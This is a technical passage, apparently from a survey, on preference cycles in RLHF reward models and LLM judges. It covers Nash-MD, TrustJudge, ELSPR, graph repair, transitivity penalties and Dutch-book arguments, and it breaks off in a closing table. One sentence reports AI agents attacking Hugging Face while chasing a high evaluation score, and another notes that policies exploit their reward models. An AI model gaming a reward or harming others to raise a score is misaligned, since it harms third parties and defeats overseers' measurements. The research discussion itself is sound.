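For the running cycle, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mix. A's win rate is 30 points above 50% against B and 10 points below it against C, so A breaks even against the mix if 0.3b = 0.1c. B's win rate is 30 points below 50% against A and 20 points above it against C, so B breaks even if 0.3a = 0.2c. So c = 3b and a = 2b, and since the shares add up to 1, the policy gives A one third of the time, B one sixth and C one half.

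To check this, multiply each win rate by how often the opponent appears:

| Challenger | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 50% |
| B | 6.7% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 50% |
| C | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 50% |

No single response beats the mix, and no other mix does either, because its win rate would be an average of the win rates of the single responses. But a policy that always gives A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C.

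C has the largest share because it beats A, even though Bradley-Terry ranks it joint last. If annotators came to prefer A to B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's share would fall from 33% to 29%, so a response can appear less often after it improves.

The payoff also matters. Zhang and colleagues train on log-odds instead of win rates, which would change the shares to 32%, 15% and 53%.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of weight τ, which makes the equilibrium unique. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the policy gives A just under 44% of the time, B just under 20% and C the rest of the time. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, doesn't cycle as simple retraining can. In each round the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference. For policies represented as tables of probabilities, they prove that after T rounds the policy's KL divergence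 from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound shrinks slowly. With τ = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds to reach 0.01.

Munos and colleagues also trained language models to summarise texts, and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare 14 policies. The best Nash-MD policy beat the one from ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. The researchers say the experiment isn't meant to show that either method is superior, because the two policies learned from different models of preference.

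The results contain a cycle. The RLHF policy beat one trained by self-play 51.1% of the time, the self-play policy beat an averaged one 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat the RLHF policy 51.0% of the time. Margins that small may well be noise. The best Nash-MD policy beat all three.

### What a mix does for a user

The guarantee that nothing beats the mix holds only before a response is drawn. The user receives a single response, and most annotators prefer some other response to it, whichever one is drawn. The strongest rival wins 60% of the time against A, 80% against B and 70% against C, which averages 68.3% when weighted by the mix's probabilities. Always giving A would keep the strongest rival's win rate at 60%.

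The rival response does no harm, because the user never sees it. But the user never sees a rival policy either, so the guarantee has no obvious benefit. The mix therefore needs a defence that doesn't depend on beating rival policies.

Munos and colleagues defend the Nash equilibrium as a better match for the diversity of human preferences. In their example, one type of person prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. Making the first type slightly rarer or more common barely changes these shares. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward, however, always gives response 1 if the first type is slightly rarer than the others and always gives response 2 if it is slightly more common.

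That steadiness is an advantage, because a slightly different sample of annotators shouldn't drastically change a product's behavior. But users benefit less than this suggests. The majorities among Condorcet's three voters form the same kind of cycle. If a policy always gives x, one voter gets their first choice, another their second and another their last. Under the equal mix, each voter gets their first, second and last choices a third of the time each. This is fairer, because the same voter no longer comes last every time, but the group as a whole is no more satisfied. Finding out which voter is asking would serve all three better.

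A developer who keeps cycles in the preference model doesn't have to use a mix of responses. The developer could accurately model the cycle in the running example and still always give A, because A loses to its strongest rival by a smaller margin than the other responses lose to theirs.

### Mistakes that stay in

A model that accurately reproduces annotators' preferences will also reproduce their mistakes. If annotators prefer C to A only because C sounds confident and they missed an error in it, the cycle results from their mistake, and a developer might prefer a model without the cycle.

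Careless mistakes matter less than systematic ones because they don't normally reverse a majority preference. Systematic mistakes remain in models that keep cycles, but also in scalar models. A scalar reward model can learn to favour length or confidence even when the data contains no cycles.

Removing a cycle does not necessarily remove the mistake behind it. Suppose exactly one majority in the running cycle is wrong. If it is C over A, the correct ranking is A, B, C, and the Bradley-Terry fit correctly puts A first. If it is B over C, the correct ranking is C, A, B, and the fit puts the second-best response first. If it is A over B, the correct ranking is B, C, A, and the fit puts the worst response first because it has kept the mistake and reversed the correct preference for C over A.

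A model that keeps the cycle shows the disagreement among the verdicts, which the fitted rewards hide, so a developer can ask the annotators to compare those three responses again. Like the fitted rewards, it doesn't identify which verdict is wrong.

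## Methods that remove or penalise intransitivity in training

A developer can address cycles by changing the model, the judge's verdicts, the graph that the verdicts form, or the training loss. These methods produce different rankings even from the single cycle in the running example (A over B 80%, B over C 70%, C over A 60%). All of them can make a judge or model more consistent, but there is less evidence on whether they make it agree better with people.

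### Scalar models

The simplest method is to fit a scalar reward model. This discards the cyclic component that Xing measured, so the developer doesn't need to look for cycles. In the running example of a cycle, the scalar model ranks A first and ties B with C. The loss in accuracy seems small, since the hybrid model that Huang and colleagues built to keep cycles beat the scalar Bradley-Terry model by less than two points on RewardBench 2.

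Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use a scalar model to decide how much weight each of several model judges deserves. All the judges share one set of scores s, but judge k has its own parameter σ_k, and the model predicts that this judge prefers response i to response j with probability

σ((s_i − s_j) / σ_k)

A large σ_k moves the predictions for that judge towards 50% and reduces its influence on the ranking. Judges with many cycles tend to get a large σ_k, because no set of scores fits their verdicts well. The fit needs no human labels, but Qian and colleagues tested it on datasets that have them, such as human ratings of machine-written summaries. It consistently did better than averaging the judges, and it also did better than calibrating each judge on human labels. The method depends on the judges having different faults. If most of them favour long responses,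 they will agree and the fit will treat them as reliable.

### Reading the verdicts differently

Some intransitivity appears only when a developer turns a judge's output into a verdict. Developers usually show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its answers differ. A may then tie with B, and B with C, even though A beats C. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most transitivity violations in their data involved ties.

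TrustJudge uses the judge's probabilities and needs no training. Suppose the judge gives A 0.55 and B 0.40 when A comes first, but A 0.25 and B 0.70 when B comes first, with 0.05 for a tie each time. The usual procedure records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. TrustJudge adds each answer's probabilities across the two orders, which gives A 0.80 and B 1.10, so B wins. Another version uses the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity under the judge model. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the rate of transitivity violations fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

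Breaking ties doesn't automatically produce this reduction. If three responses are all tied and a coin toss breaks each tie, they form a cycle 25% of the time. The low observed rate suggests that the probabilities behind the ties are fairly transitive.

Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy against human-checked labels rose by 1.19 to 6.85 points, depending on the size of the judge. But their measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one response is better. Breaking those ties at random would get half of them right, so part of the gain comes from the scoring rule.

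### Filtering a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge can inherit its intransitivity. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filter the verdicts first. Their large judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared the answers of 14 language models to each question, in every pair and in both orders. The filter then works as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, or arrows both ways if the two orders gave different winners.
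2. Find the strongly connected components, which are groups of responses where a path of arrows leads from each response to every other. Any cycle lies inside one of these groups.
3. Within each group, discard the arrows and rank the responses by their number of wins, with equal numbers counting as a tie.
4. Keep only the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking.

The filter keeps about 80% of the verdicts. If it received the majority verdicts of the running cycle, it would keep none, because each of the three responses has one win and the filter would treat them as tied. The small judge would then learn nothing from these responses, which is at least cautious, since the verdicts give no basis for ranking them.

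Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either raw or filtered verdicts from five sets of questions, then tested it on answers from seven other models. On average, 64.28% of responses were in a non-transitive group after training on raw verdicts, and 50.50% after training on filtered ones. These figures are high because the measure is strict. If a judge ranks four responses consistently except for a tie between the first and last, all four count as non-transitive, although no three of them form a strict cycle.

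Removing a random 20% of the verdicts had almost no effect. When Yu and colleagues trained and tested on the same sets of questions, the rate averaged 60% with raw data, 60% with random removal and 47% with ELSPR. ELSPR also helped when they started from Llama-3.1-8B and when they let the judge declare ties.

The comparison with random filtering shows that it matters which verdicts are removed, but not that it matters because of cycles. Whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the large judge's verdict, ELSPR drops at least one of the two verdicts, so it removes a lot of position bias along with the cycles. A filter that dropped only these order-dependent verdicts would help to separate the two effects.

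Agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions with four annotators each, a difference of roughly four questions. There was little room for improvement, since the annotators agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time. Even so, Qwen2.5-Max, whose filtered verdicts were used to train the small judge, agreed with people more often than that judge did (68.9%), although 67.96% of Qwen2.5-Max's responses were in non-transitive groups.

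### Repairing the comparison graph

A developer can also repair the verdicts while the policy is training. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and a model judge compares every pair. Each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie adds no arrow. The method then deletes the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles (a minimum feedback arc set). Finding this set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large graph, but exhaustive search is feasible for up to ten responses. A response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, standardised across the responses to that prompt.

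The method counts arrows and ignores how strong each preference is. Deleting any one arrow breaks the running cycle, so there are three equally good repairs, which give the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. The repaired rewards are free of cycles, but which response gets the highest reward depends on how the program breaks the tie. If the reward were each response's win rate, all three would receive the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from them.

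Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 queries with five kinds of reward:

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0 | 7.25 | 6.86 | 7.95 |
| A score for each response | 48.5 | 8.00 | 7.45 | 8.18 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.7 | 7.36 | 7.46 | 8.26 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 7.65 | 7.23 | 8.40 |
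| Elo rating | 51.8 | 7.83 | 6.91 | 8.39 |
| Repaired graph | 52.7 | 8.00 | 7.56 | 8.42 |

With the smaller Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the repaired graph scored only 0.5 points higher than the win rate on Arena-Hard and slightly lower on WritingBench.

The most important comparison is with the win rate. If a prompt has no ties and no cycles, standardising wins minus losses gives exactly the same rewards as standardising win rates. Any real gain over win rates must therefore come from prompts with ties or cycles. On RewardBench 2, 2.3% to 6.7% of prompts had cycles, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The share may be higher in training, since responses from a single policy are probably closer in quality.

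The ablations test other ways to break cycles. On Arena-Hard, the win-rate method scored 51.2, deleting arrows at random 51.6, reversing arrows 51.0, and deleting the minimum set of arrows 52.7. The gap between deleting the minimum set and reversing arrows is surprisingly large, because deleting or reversing the same arrow in a group of three leads to the same standardised rewards, and in larger groups the rewards are usually similar. Either the two versions chose different arrows, or much of the gap is noise, which is a real possibility because each score is the highest that a method reached at any training step in two runs.

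More persuasively, the repaired graph beat the win rate by 0.6 to 1.5 points with four sets of judge instructions, and by an average of 1.3 points with three judges. It also stayed ahead with groups of four to seven responses.

Liu and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy against RewardBench 2's labels under four sets of instructions, and the more accurate versions had more cycles. The least accurate was right 76.8% of the time and had cycles on 2.3% of prompts, while the most accurate was right 85.7% of the time and had cycles on 6.7%. Ties could explain this, because a tie adds no arrow to the graph but counts as a wrong answer. The researchers didn't check whether the repaired verdicts were more accurate than the originals, and they used language models to score the final policies.

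Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, did compare repaired data with human labels. Their method, REPAIR, ranks responses by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and then trains on every pair that the ranking implies. In the running cycle, this puts A first with B and C tied, as Bradley-Terry does. To test it, they took human comparisons of summaries, flipped 10% of the labels at random, and trained Llama-3-8B with and without the repair:

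| Training data | Sets of five summaries with no cycle | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| 10% of labels flipped | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Flipped labels, then repaired | 95.4% | 70.1% |

These conditions favour repair, because the flipped labels are errors by design and not systematic. Yet the repair improved consistency without improving agreement with people. Some of the extra consistency may come from more data, since the repaired set had 30,900 comparisons and the flipped set had 14,800. Most of the improvement over the untrained model, in both columns, came from ordinary training on the flipped labels.

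They also argue that a transitive judge is more useful to a sorting algorithm, which infers many comparisons from a few. Phi-3-mini was less accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo but more transitive, and its rankings were slightly better, with a correlation with human rankings of 0.339 against 0.335. However, Mistral-7B was more transitive than either and produced the worst rankings, at 0.277. Across the five models they tested, more accurate models produced better rankings, except that Phi-3-mini did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

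### A penalty in the loss

A transitivity penalty changes the training loss and leaves the data unchanged. Suppose a pairwise preference model is learning the cycle in the running example. Its usual loss is the sum of the cross-entropies on the three pairs, which is lowest when each predicted probability q equals the rate p in the data. The penalty adds λS² to this loss, where the loop sum S is the total of the predicted log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

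Increasing a pair's log-odds changes its cross-entropy at the rate q − p and changes the penalty at the rate 2λS. At the minimum, the two rates cancel out, so for every pair

q = p − 2λS

The last term is the same for all three pairs, so the penalty lowers each probability by the same amount, d = 2λS:

| λ | d | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Loop sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 2.64 |
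| 0.013 | 0.05 | 75% | 65% | 55% | 1.92 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.15 | 65% | 55% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Very large | 0.20 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0 |

The cycle disappears when λ is about 0.04, because the model no longer predicts that C beats A. With a slightly larger λ it ranks the responses A, B, C. As λ grows further, the predictions approach the Bradley-Terry fit, in which B and C tie.

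A penalty of λ = 0.04 removes the cycle and raises the average cross-entropy from 0.595 to 0.617, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit, reached in the limit, raises it to 0.680. A developer who only wants a ranking can therefore use a light penalty and keep the majority preference for B over C.

Deleting the weakest edge, C over A, also gives the ranking A, B, C. But a Bradley-Terry model that fits the two remaining pairs exactly must predict that A beats C 90.3% of the time, whereas annotators choose A only 40% of the time. Its average loss on all three pairs is 0.85, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% every time. Deletion therefore produces a reasonable ranking but makes the model far too confident in it. The penalty makes the model less confident about every pair.

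The penalty also changes preferences that are already transitive. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the loop sum is 0.405. A very large λ would change these rates to about 57%, 57% and 63%. To avoid this, a developer could apply the penalty only when all three predictions around a loop are above 50%.

Because S depends only on the model's predictions, training could apply the penalty to responses that nobody has compared. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) makes a general case for penalties that, like this one, need no labels. He proposes giving a language model a budget and a list of prices, and asking what it would buy. If it buys X when it could have afforded Y, it has revealed a preference for X over Y. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that a utility function can explain a set of such choices exactly when the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes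 a strict preference.

The penalty is how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Suppose a model spends $10 on X when Y costs $9, and later contradicts that choice by spending $10 on Y when X costs $8. If the budgets were just over 10% smaller, the model could not have afforded Y the first time, so the penalty is 0.1. Andrews also considers measuring how much money someone could extract from the model, which is closer to the exploitation standard. That measure is inconvenient for training because it can jump when a choice changes slightly.

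Andrews ran no training experiments, and he stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing terrible goals. A model that has learned nothing can also satisfy an intransitivity penalty by predicting 50% for every pair, which makes the loop sum zero. Only labelled comparisons keep the predictions informative.

### Training against bounded Dutch books

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) trains language models with a related penalty, which applies to incoherent probabilities rather than preferences. The penalty is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model at prices set by its probabilities (a Dutch book), if the trader can combine only a few claims at a time. For example, if a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%, the trader can sell it a $1 bet on each, collect $1.20 and pay out $1, a profit of $0.10 per bet.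 The trader can also profit if the model gives the same claim different probabilities when the question is formatted differently.

A model can avoid every Dutch book and still have a preference cycle. Suppose the rates in the running cycle are a judge's probabilities that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If "better" is transitive, at most two of these claims are true, so a trader who sells bets on all three collects $2.10 and pays out at most $2. Lowering each probability by 3.3 points removes the profit, but the resulting probabilities of 76.7%, 66.7% and 56.7% still form a cycle. The majority preferences of Condorcet's three voters add up to exactly 2, so the trader can't profit from them either.

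Dragonevskiy proves several results, some of which extend older ones:

- The profit of a bounded trader equals the largest incoherence within any group of claims that the trader can combine. Checking small groups is feasible, but checking all claims together is NP-complete.
- Perfect next-word prediction can itself produce incoherence. If two authors disagree about a claim and write in different styles, the ideal predictor might give the claim 70% in one style and 30% in the other. More data would not change this.
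- If a model's probabilities are nearly coherent, the uncertainty in a chain of reasoning grows by at most a fixed amount per step.
- Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always brings them closer to the truth, as measured by squared error.

The last result means that a model can be coherent without losing accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model. Dragonevskiy also conjectures that a model trained to give a range of probabilities would learn ranges that match its real uncertainty. The experiments only train models to give single probabilities, so they don't test this.

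Another prediction was that training against small groups of claims would not improve coherence on larger ones. In the first experiment, coherence on conjunctions, which the training didn't target, barely changed. But in the second, coherence on untrained chains such as "A is higher than B, and B is higher than C" improved in all ten runs.

In the first training experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to judge whether factual claims were true, with or without the penalty. The penalty reduced the trader's profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003, but accuracy on unseen facts fell from 86.2% to 78.9%. Half of the runs collapsed. Some models gave every claim a probability of about 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

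Dragonevskiy then added an anchor, an extra loss that keeps the probabilities of known facts close to the truth. Across ten runs, accuracy with both the anchor and the penalty was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without either. A later ablation used the anchor alone:

| Training | Profit on negations | Profit across question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
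| Facts, anchor and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the penalty made the model more consistent across formats. The results were similar for Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family. One of four runs at 7 billion parameters collapsed, but a small follow-up with different settings did not. Dragonevskiy also found that the 7-billion-parameter model looked coherent before training partly because nearly all its judgements were almost certain. The paper has had no external peer review.

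These experiments measure accuracy on facts, such as which of two mountains is higher, not agreement with human preferences. In a preference model, human labels would have to serve as the anchor. If the labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no prediction can satisfy both the anchor and a transitivity penalty, and λ sets how far the penalty overrides the labels.

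## Whether to penalise intransitivity that nobody exploits

A transitivity penalty makes a reward model more consistent but reduces its agreement with its labels, so a developer needs a reason to set the penalty's weight λ above zero. If nobody is exploiting the model, four other reasons might apply. The possibility of exploitation may be enough, a cycle may prove that somebody made a mistake, training may need a best response as its target, or the reward model may help train an agent that later faces adversaries.

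### Exploitation that never happens

In a passage that Levy quotes, the philosopher David Lewis remarks that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" to exploit people with Dutch books, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to deal with him. Money pumps are probably just as rare. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant. His argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* supplies the first two premises below, and a developer who wants to use it to justify a penalty has to add the third:

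1. In some possible situation, cyclic preferences force an agent to do something irrational, namely to pay knowingly for what it could have kept for free.
2. If a set of preferences forces an irrational choice in any possible situation, that set is irrational in every situation.
3. A reward model should not have preferences that would be irrational in an agent.

Gustafsson defends the second premise by saying that there is no rational luck, and compares this to moral luck. In a familiar example of moral luck, two drivers are equally reckless but only one hits somebody. If luck doesn't make the driver who hits nobody any less reckless, then never meeting the dean doesn't make the candidate any more rational.

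Some critics reply that it matters how much harm intransitivity does and how much effort it takes to avoid. MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, compares avoiding intransitive preferences for fear of money pumps to never going outside for fear of attack. Keeping all of one's preferences transitive can take a lot of knowledge and computation, and most people who ask about them aren't trying to take advantage. MacIver makes an exception for investment markets. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that incoherence does harm, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's beliefs about PSA testing, which screens for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to losses. That study concerns probabilities rather than preferences, and a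 failure to find losses doesn't show that there were none.

Gustafsson can accept all of this. He says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. This answers the critics, but it also makes his argument less useful to a developer. A penalty can reduce accuracy, and nothing in the argument shows a benefit that would make up for it.

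The third premise is the least convincing. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to form a real mental ranking of the options when comparing them, but a reward model that outputs 60% for C against A is predicting what annotators will choose. A pollster who finds that most voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't acquire cyclic preferences herself, and changing one of the figures to remove the cycle would make her results less accurate. Gustafsson's requirement applies more naturally to an agent that acts on the predictions than to the model that makes them.

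### What a cycle proves

Lewis thought that Dutch books matter because they expose two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. A similar argument against cycles doesn't depend on exploitation. Suppose three answers to a medical question have a true order of accuracy, and a reward model judges which answer in each pair is more accurate. If its three verdicts form a cycle, no order agrees with all of them, so at least one is wrong.

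This argument is valid, but it applies only when a true ranking exists. Condorcet's three voters don't have one as a group, and all three of their majority verdicts describe the group correctly.

Even when there is a true ranking, removing a cycle can make the verdicts less accurate. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is right about two of the three pairs. A judge that ranks the answers C, B, A is transitive but wrong about all three. Reversing the cycle's preference for C over A makes every verdict right, but reversing either of the others leaves only one right, so reversing one at random lowers expected accuracy from 67% to 56%. A penalty improves accuracy only if it tends to reverse the wrong verdict, which requires the judge to be less confident when it is wrong.

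Language models are often consistent when they are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and scored the answers' consistency from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

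Answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were still wrong less often than the others (5.8% versus 34%). The experiment measured stability under variations of a question, not transitivity. It also counted a question separately for each kind of variation, so the number of distinct mistakes was much smaller than 2,014.

Other measures of consistency have the same limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a test's items agree. A higher alpha doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge, because correlated errors can raise it.

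The error behind a cycle may also be minor. Model judges tend to be most intransitive about responses of similar quality. In its review of earlier work, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that disagreement between judges and people is also concentrated in such pairs, and that people disagree with each other about them. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm.

A better reason for a penalty is that labels are scarce. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) assumes in an appendix that the true win rates among K responses come from a scalar reward and that every pair has the same number of labels. A scalar model can then learn about A against B from how each does against C, while estimating each pair separately uses only that pair's labels. The upper bound on the scalar model's largest error is lower than the bound for separate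 estimates by a factor that grows roughly as √K. For ten responses with win rates near 50%, the scalar model cuts the standard error of each estimated win rate by more than half.

If the preferences are really cyclic, a scalar model also makes an error that more labels can't remove. In the running cycle (A over B 80%, B over C 70%, C over A 60%), that error is 20 percentage points on each pair. Of Formenti and colleagues' two estimators, the scalar one still has the lower expected squared error with one label per pair. The two are about equal with two labels, and estimating each pair separately is better with three or more. If the cyclic error were only 2 points on each pair, the scalar estimator would do better up to about 200 labels per pair.

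Many preference datasets have one label per pair, and Xing found only a small cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena. Some penalty on intransitivity could therefore improve accuracy on ordinary data, as long as the penalty weakens as the number of labels grows. The benefit may be smaller for a neural network than in this calculation, because a network already shares information between similar responses.

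### Whether training needs a best response

Training is supposed to move a policy towards the best response, but in a cycle every response loses to another. A penalty can remove the cycle and give training a clear target. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) agree that cyclic preferences leave no well-defined optimal policy, but they change what counts as optimal instead of changing the preferences.

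For a single criterion, an equilibrium policy already does this, although it can give a user a response when most annotators prefer another. Levy points out that preferences between pairs don't determine a choice among three, so a developer could use a simpler solution and ask annotators to pick the best of three responses whenever their pairwise verdicts form a cycle. This takes an extra question, but the answer comes from the annotators.

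With several criteria, one can look for a Blackwell winner, the policy whose lowest win rate across all criteria and rival policies is as high as possible. Suppose response X beats Y 90% of the time on accuracy, and Y beats X 90% of the time on brevity. A policy that gives each response half the time has a win rate of only 30% against X on accuracy, because its win rate is 50% when it gives X and 10% when it gives Y. It also has a 30% win rate against Y on brevity. Any other mix does worse in one of these comparisons, so no policy can guarantee a 50% win rate, even though neither criterion contains a cycle.

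Concentrating on the worst case also lets a trivial criterion determine what the policy does. *Back to Blackwell* reduces this problem by penalising rival policies for moving away from a reference model. For each prompt, the paper's training method, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the policy currently does worst and trains on it. The resulting models outperformed the baselines on tests of instruction following and general chat. Asking the judge about each criterion separately also reduced intransitivity without a penalty, though it didn't eliminate it.

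Penalising intransitivity is another way to choose a response, but it makes the preference model's predictions less accurate. The alternatives avoid this, though they have other drawbacks. A developer can use one model to predict preferences and a separate rule to choose a response, so the need for a training target doesn't justify changing the predictions.

### Agents that meet adversaries later

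An agent trained on a cyclic preference model might later meet someone like the contract broker. Bales accepts that this kind of risk can be a reason to have consistent preferences, so a developer might want to remove the cycle before deployment.

But a penalty on the reward model may not be enough, since even a scalar reward model can produce a policy whose choices form a cycle across prompts. The developer needs to check the agent's own choices.

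The agent can have its own protections. MacIver mentions memory of earlier trades and people's tendency to prefer what they already have. The second can be enough to break a cycle. Suppose an agent follows the predictions in the running example, but switches only if the new option's predicted win rate is above 65%. It will move from C to B and from B to A, then stay with A because C's win rate against A is only 60%. But it will also reject small but real improvements. If every step of the cycle had an 80% win rate, the threshold would have to be so high that the agent would rarely switch.

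Competition between exploiters would not remove the problem. Etchart suggests that it would drive down the price, but Gustafsson replies in a footnote to *Money-Pump Arguments* that although each exploiter might earn less, their victims would still lose money. The developer of a trading agent therefore has a good reason to penalise exploitable choices directly, using test offers like those the agent will face.

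Every reward model has an adversary, the policy trained on it. Formenti and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while pursuing a high score in an evaluation. A policy can pursue a misleading score even when the reward model's preferences contain no cycle.

Formenti and colleagues train two language models against each other to find errors that a policy could exploit. One writes a response, and the other writes an alternative meant to make several preference models disagree about which is better. Among pairs with unusually high disagreement, the preference models' average prediction contradicted a synthetic judge 29.7% of the time, compared with 19.4% for all pairs. The synthetic judge stood in for people, so this isn't direct evidence about human preferences. But human labels for such pairs could correct errors that a transitivity penalty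 would miss because they don't form cycles.

### What a penalty costs

A penalty on intransitivity has to override a majority preference, and which one it overrides can be arbitrary. When each pair in the running cycle has the same number of labels, a light penalty overrides the narrowest majority, C over A. Suppose instead that A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 700 of 1,000, and C beats A in 600 of 1,000. If the loss counts every label equally, the prediction for a pair with 10 labels moves 100 times as far as the prediction for a pair with 1,000. A very heavy penalty then leaves the other two predictions almost unchanged but predicts that A beats B only 23% of the time, although annotators chose A 80% of the time.

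This is reasonable if a true ranking exists, since ten labels are weak evidence. But if the preferences really are cyclic, the penalty reverses a majority just because the developer collected fewer labels for that pair. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) acknowledges that a complete ranking is hard to produce when cycles are real.

One can ask people whether a ranking represents them better once their inconsistencies are removed. The Analytic Hierarchy Process is a decision method that turns comparisons between pairs of options into scores. According to *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2013), its inventor, Thomas Saaty, held that comparisons should be nearly consistent to approximate people's real preferences well. Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested this with graduate students and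 found that removing intransitivity did not make the results represent their preferences better. *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries* reports that eighteen students used the method to rank cars, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies, and most students said the new ranking was no better. The experiment was small and relied on the students' own opinions, but it addresses the reporting standard directly.

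A penalty can also hide disagreement within a pool of labellers. If Condorcet's three voters supply the labels, each step of the cycle has a win rate of two thirds. A very heavy penalty moves all three predictions to 50%, the same as if nobody had a preference. A developer might conclude that the choice doesn't matter, even though every voter has a firm ranking. Keeping the cycle would only partly solve this, because two equally large groups with opposite rankings produce 50% on every pair and no cycle. Recording who gave each label would reveal both kinds of disagreement.

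Intransitivity can also help diagnose problems in a model judge. Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, notes that researchers commonly associate consistency with a person's rationality and ability to tell options apart, and the same idea can be applied to models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on repeated comparisons, although many questions produced almost no changes and others were close to a coin toss. If two runs disagree 14% of the time because of random error, cycles should appear in about 7% of triples. A much higher rate would suggest another cause, such as a criterion that changes from pair to pair.

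Once training penalises cycles, a low cycle rate no longer shows that the judge can tell responses apart. Formenti and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In some of Dragonevskiy's training runs, for example, the models became coherent by giving every claim a probability of about 50%. A developer who uses a penalty therefore needs a separate test of accuracy, preferably against human labels.

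A penalty can also turn preferential gaps into rankings. In the wedding toast example, a heavy penalty would place the moving toast between the two versions of the funny one, as Bradley-Terry does, even though annotators can't compare it with either. Such gaps are less objectionable than cycles by the exploitation standard, because Gustafsson's simplest money pump for gaps doesn't force the agent to accept the last trade, and his stronger version needs an extra principle of caution. Restricting the penalty to clear majority cycles would avoid most of the problem.

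### Verdicts by case

Whether consistency is a good sign depends partly on whether the judgement concerns facts or values. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which language models judge one another, consistent judges tended to agree with the group on subjective qualities, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.90, while the correlation for factual accuracy was 0.50. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the factual correlation runs from −0.08 to 0.84. The paper's explanation is that a judge can be consistently wrong about facts but not about subjective qualities. However, a judge asked to report a group's values can also be consistently wrong about them.

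The representation standard favours a penalty in every case below, because it makes preferences easier to represent with a utility function. Under the other two standards, whether to penalise depends on who the cycle harms and what the model is supposed to report.

| Case | Exploitation standard | Representation standard | Reporting standard | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factual judgments | No reason for a penalty, since nobody trades on the verdicts | Favours a penalty | Favours a light penalty when labels are scarce, if accuracy improves | Representation and reporting agree on a light penalty |
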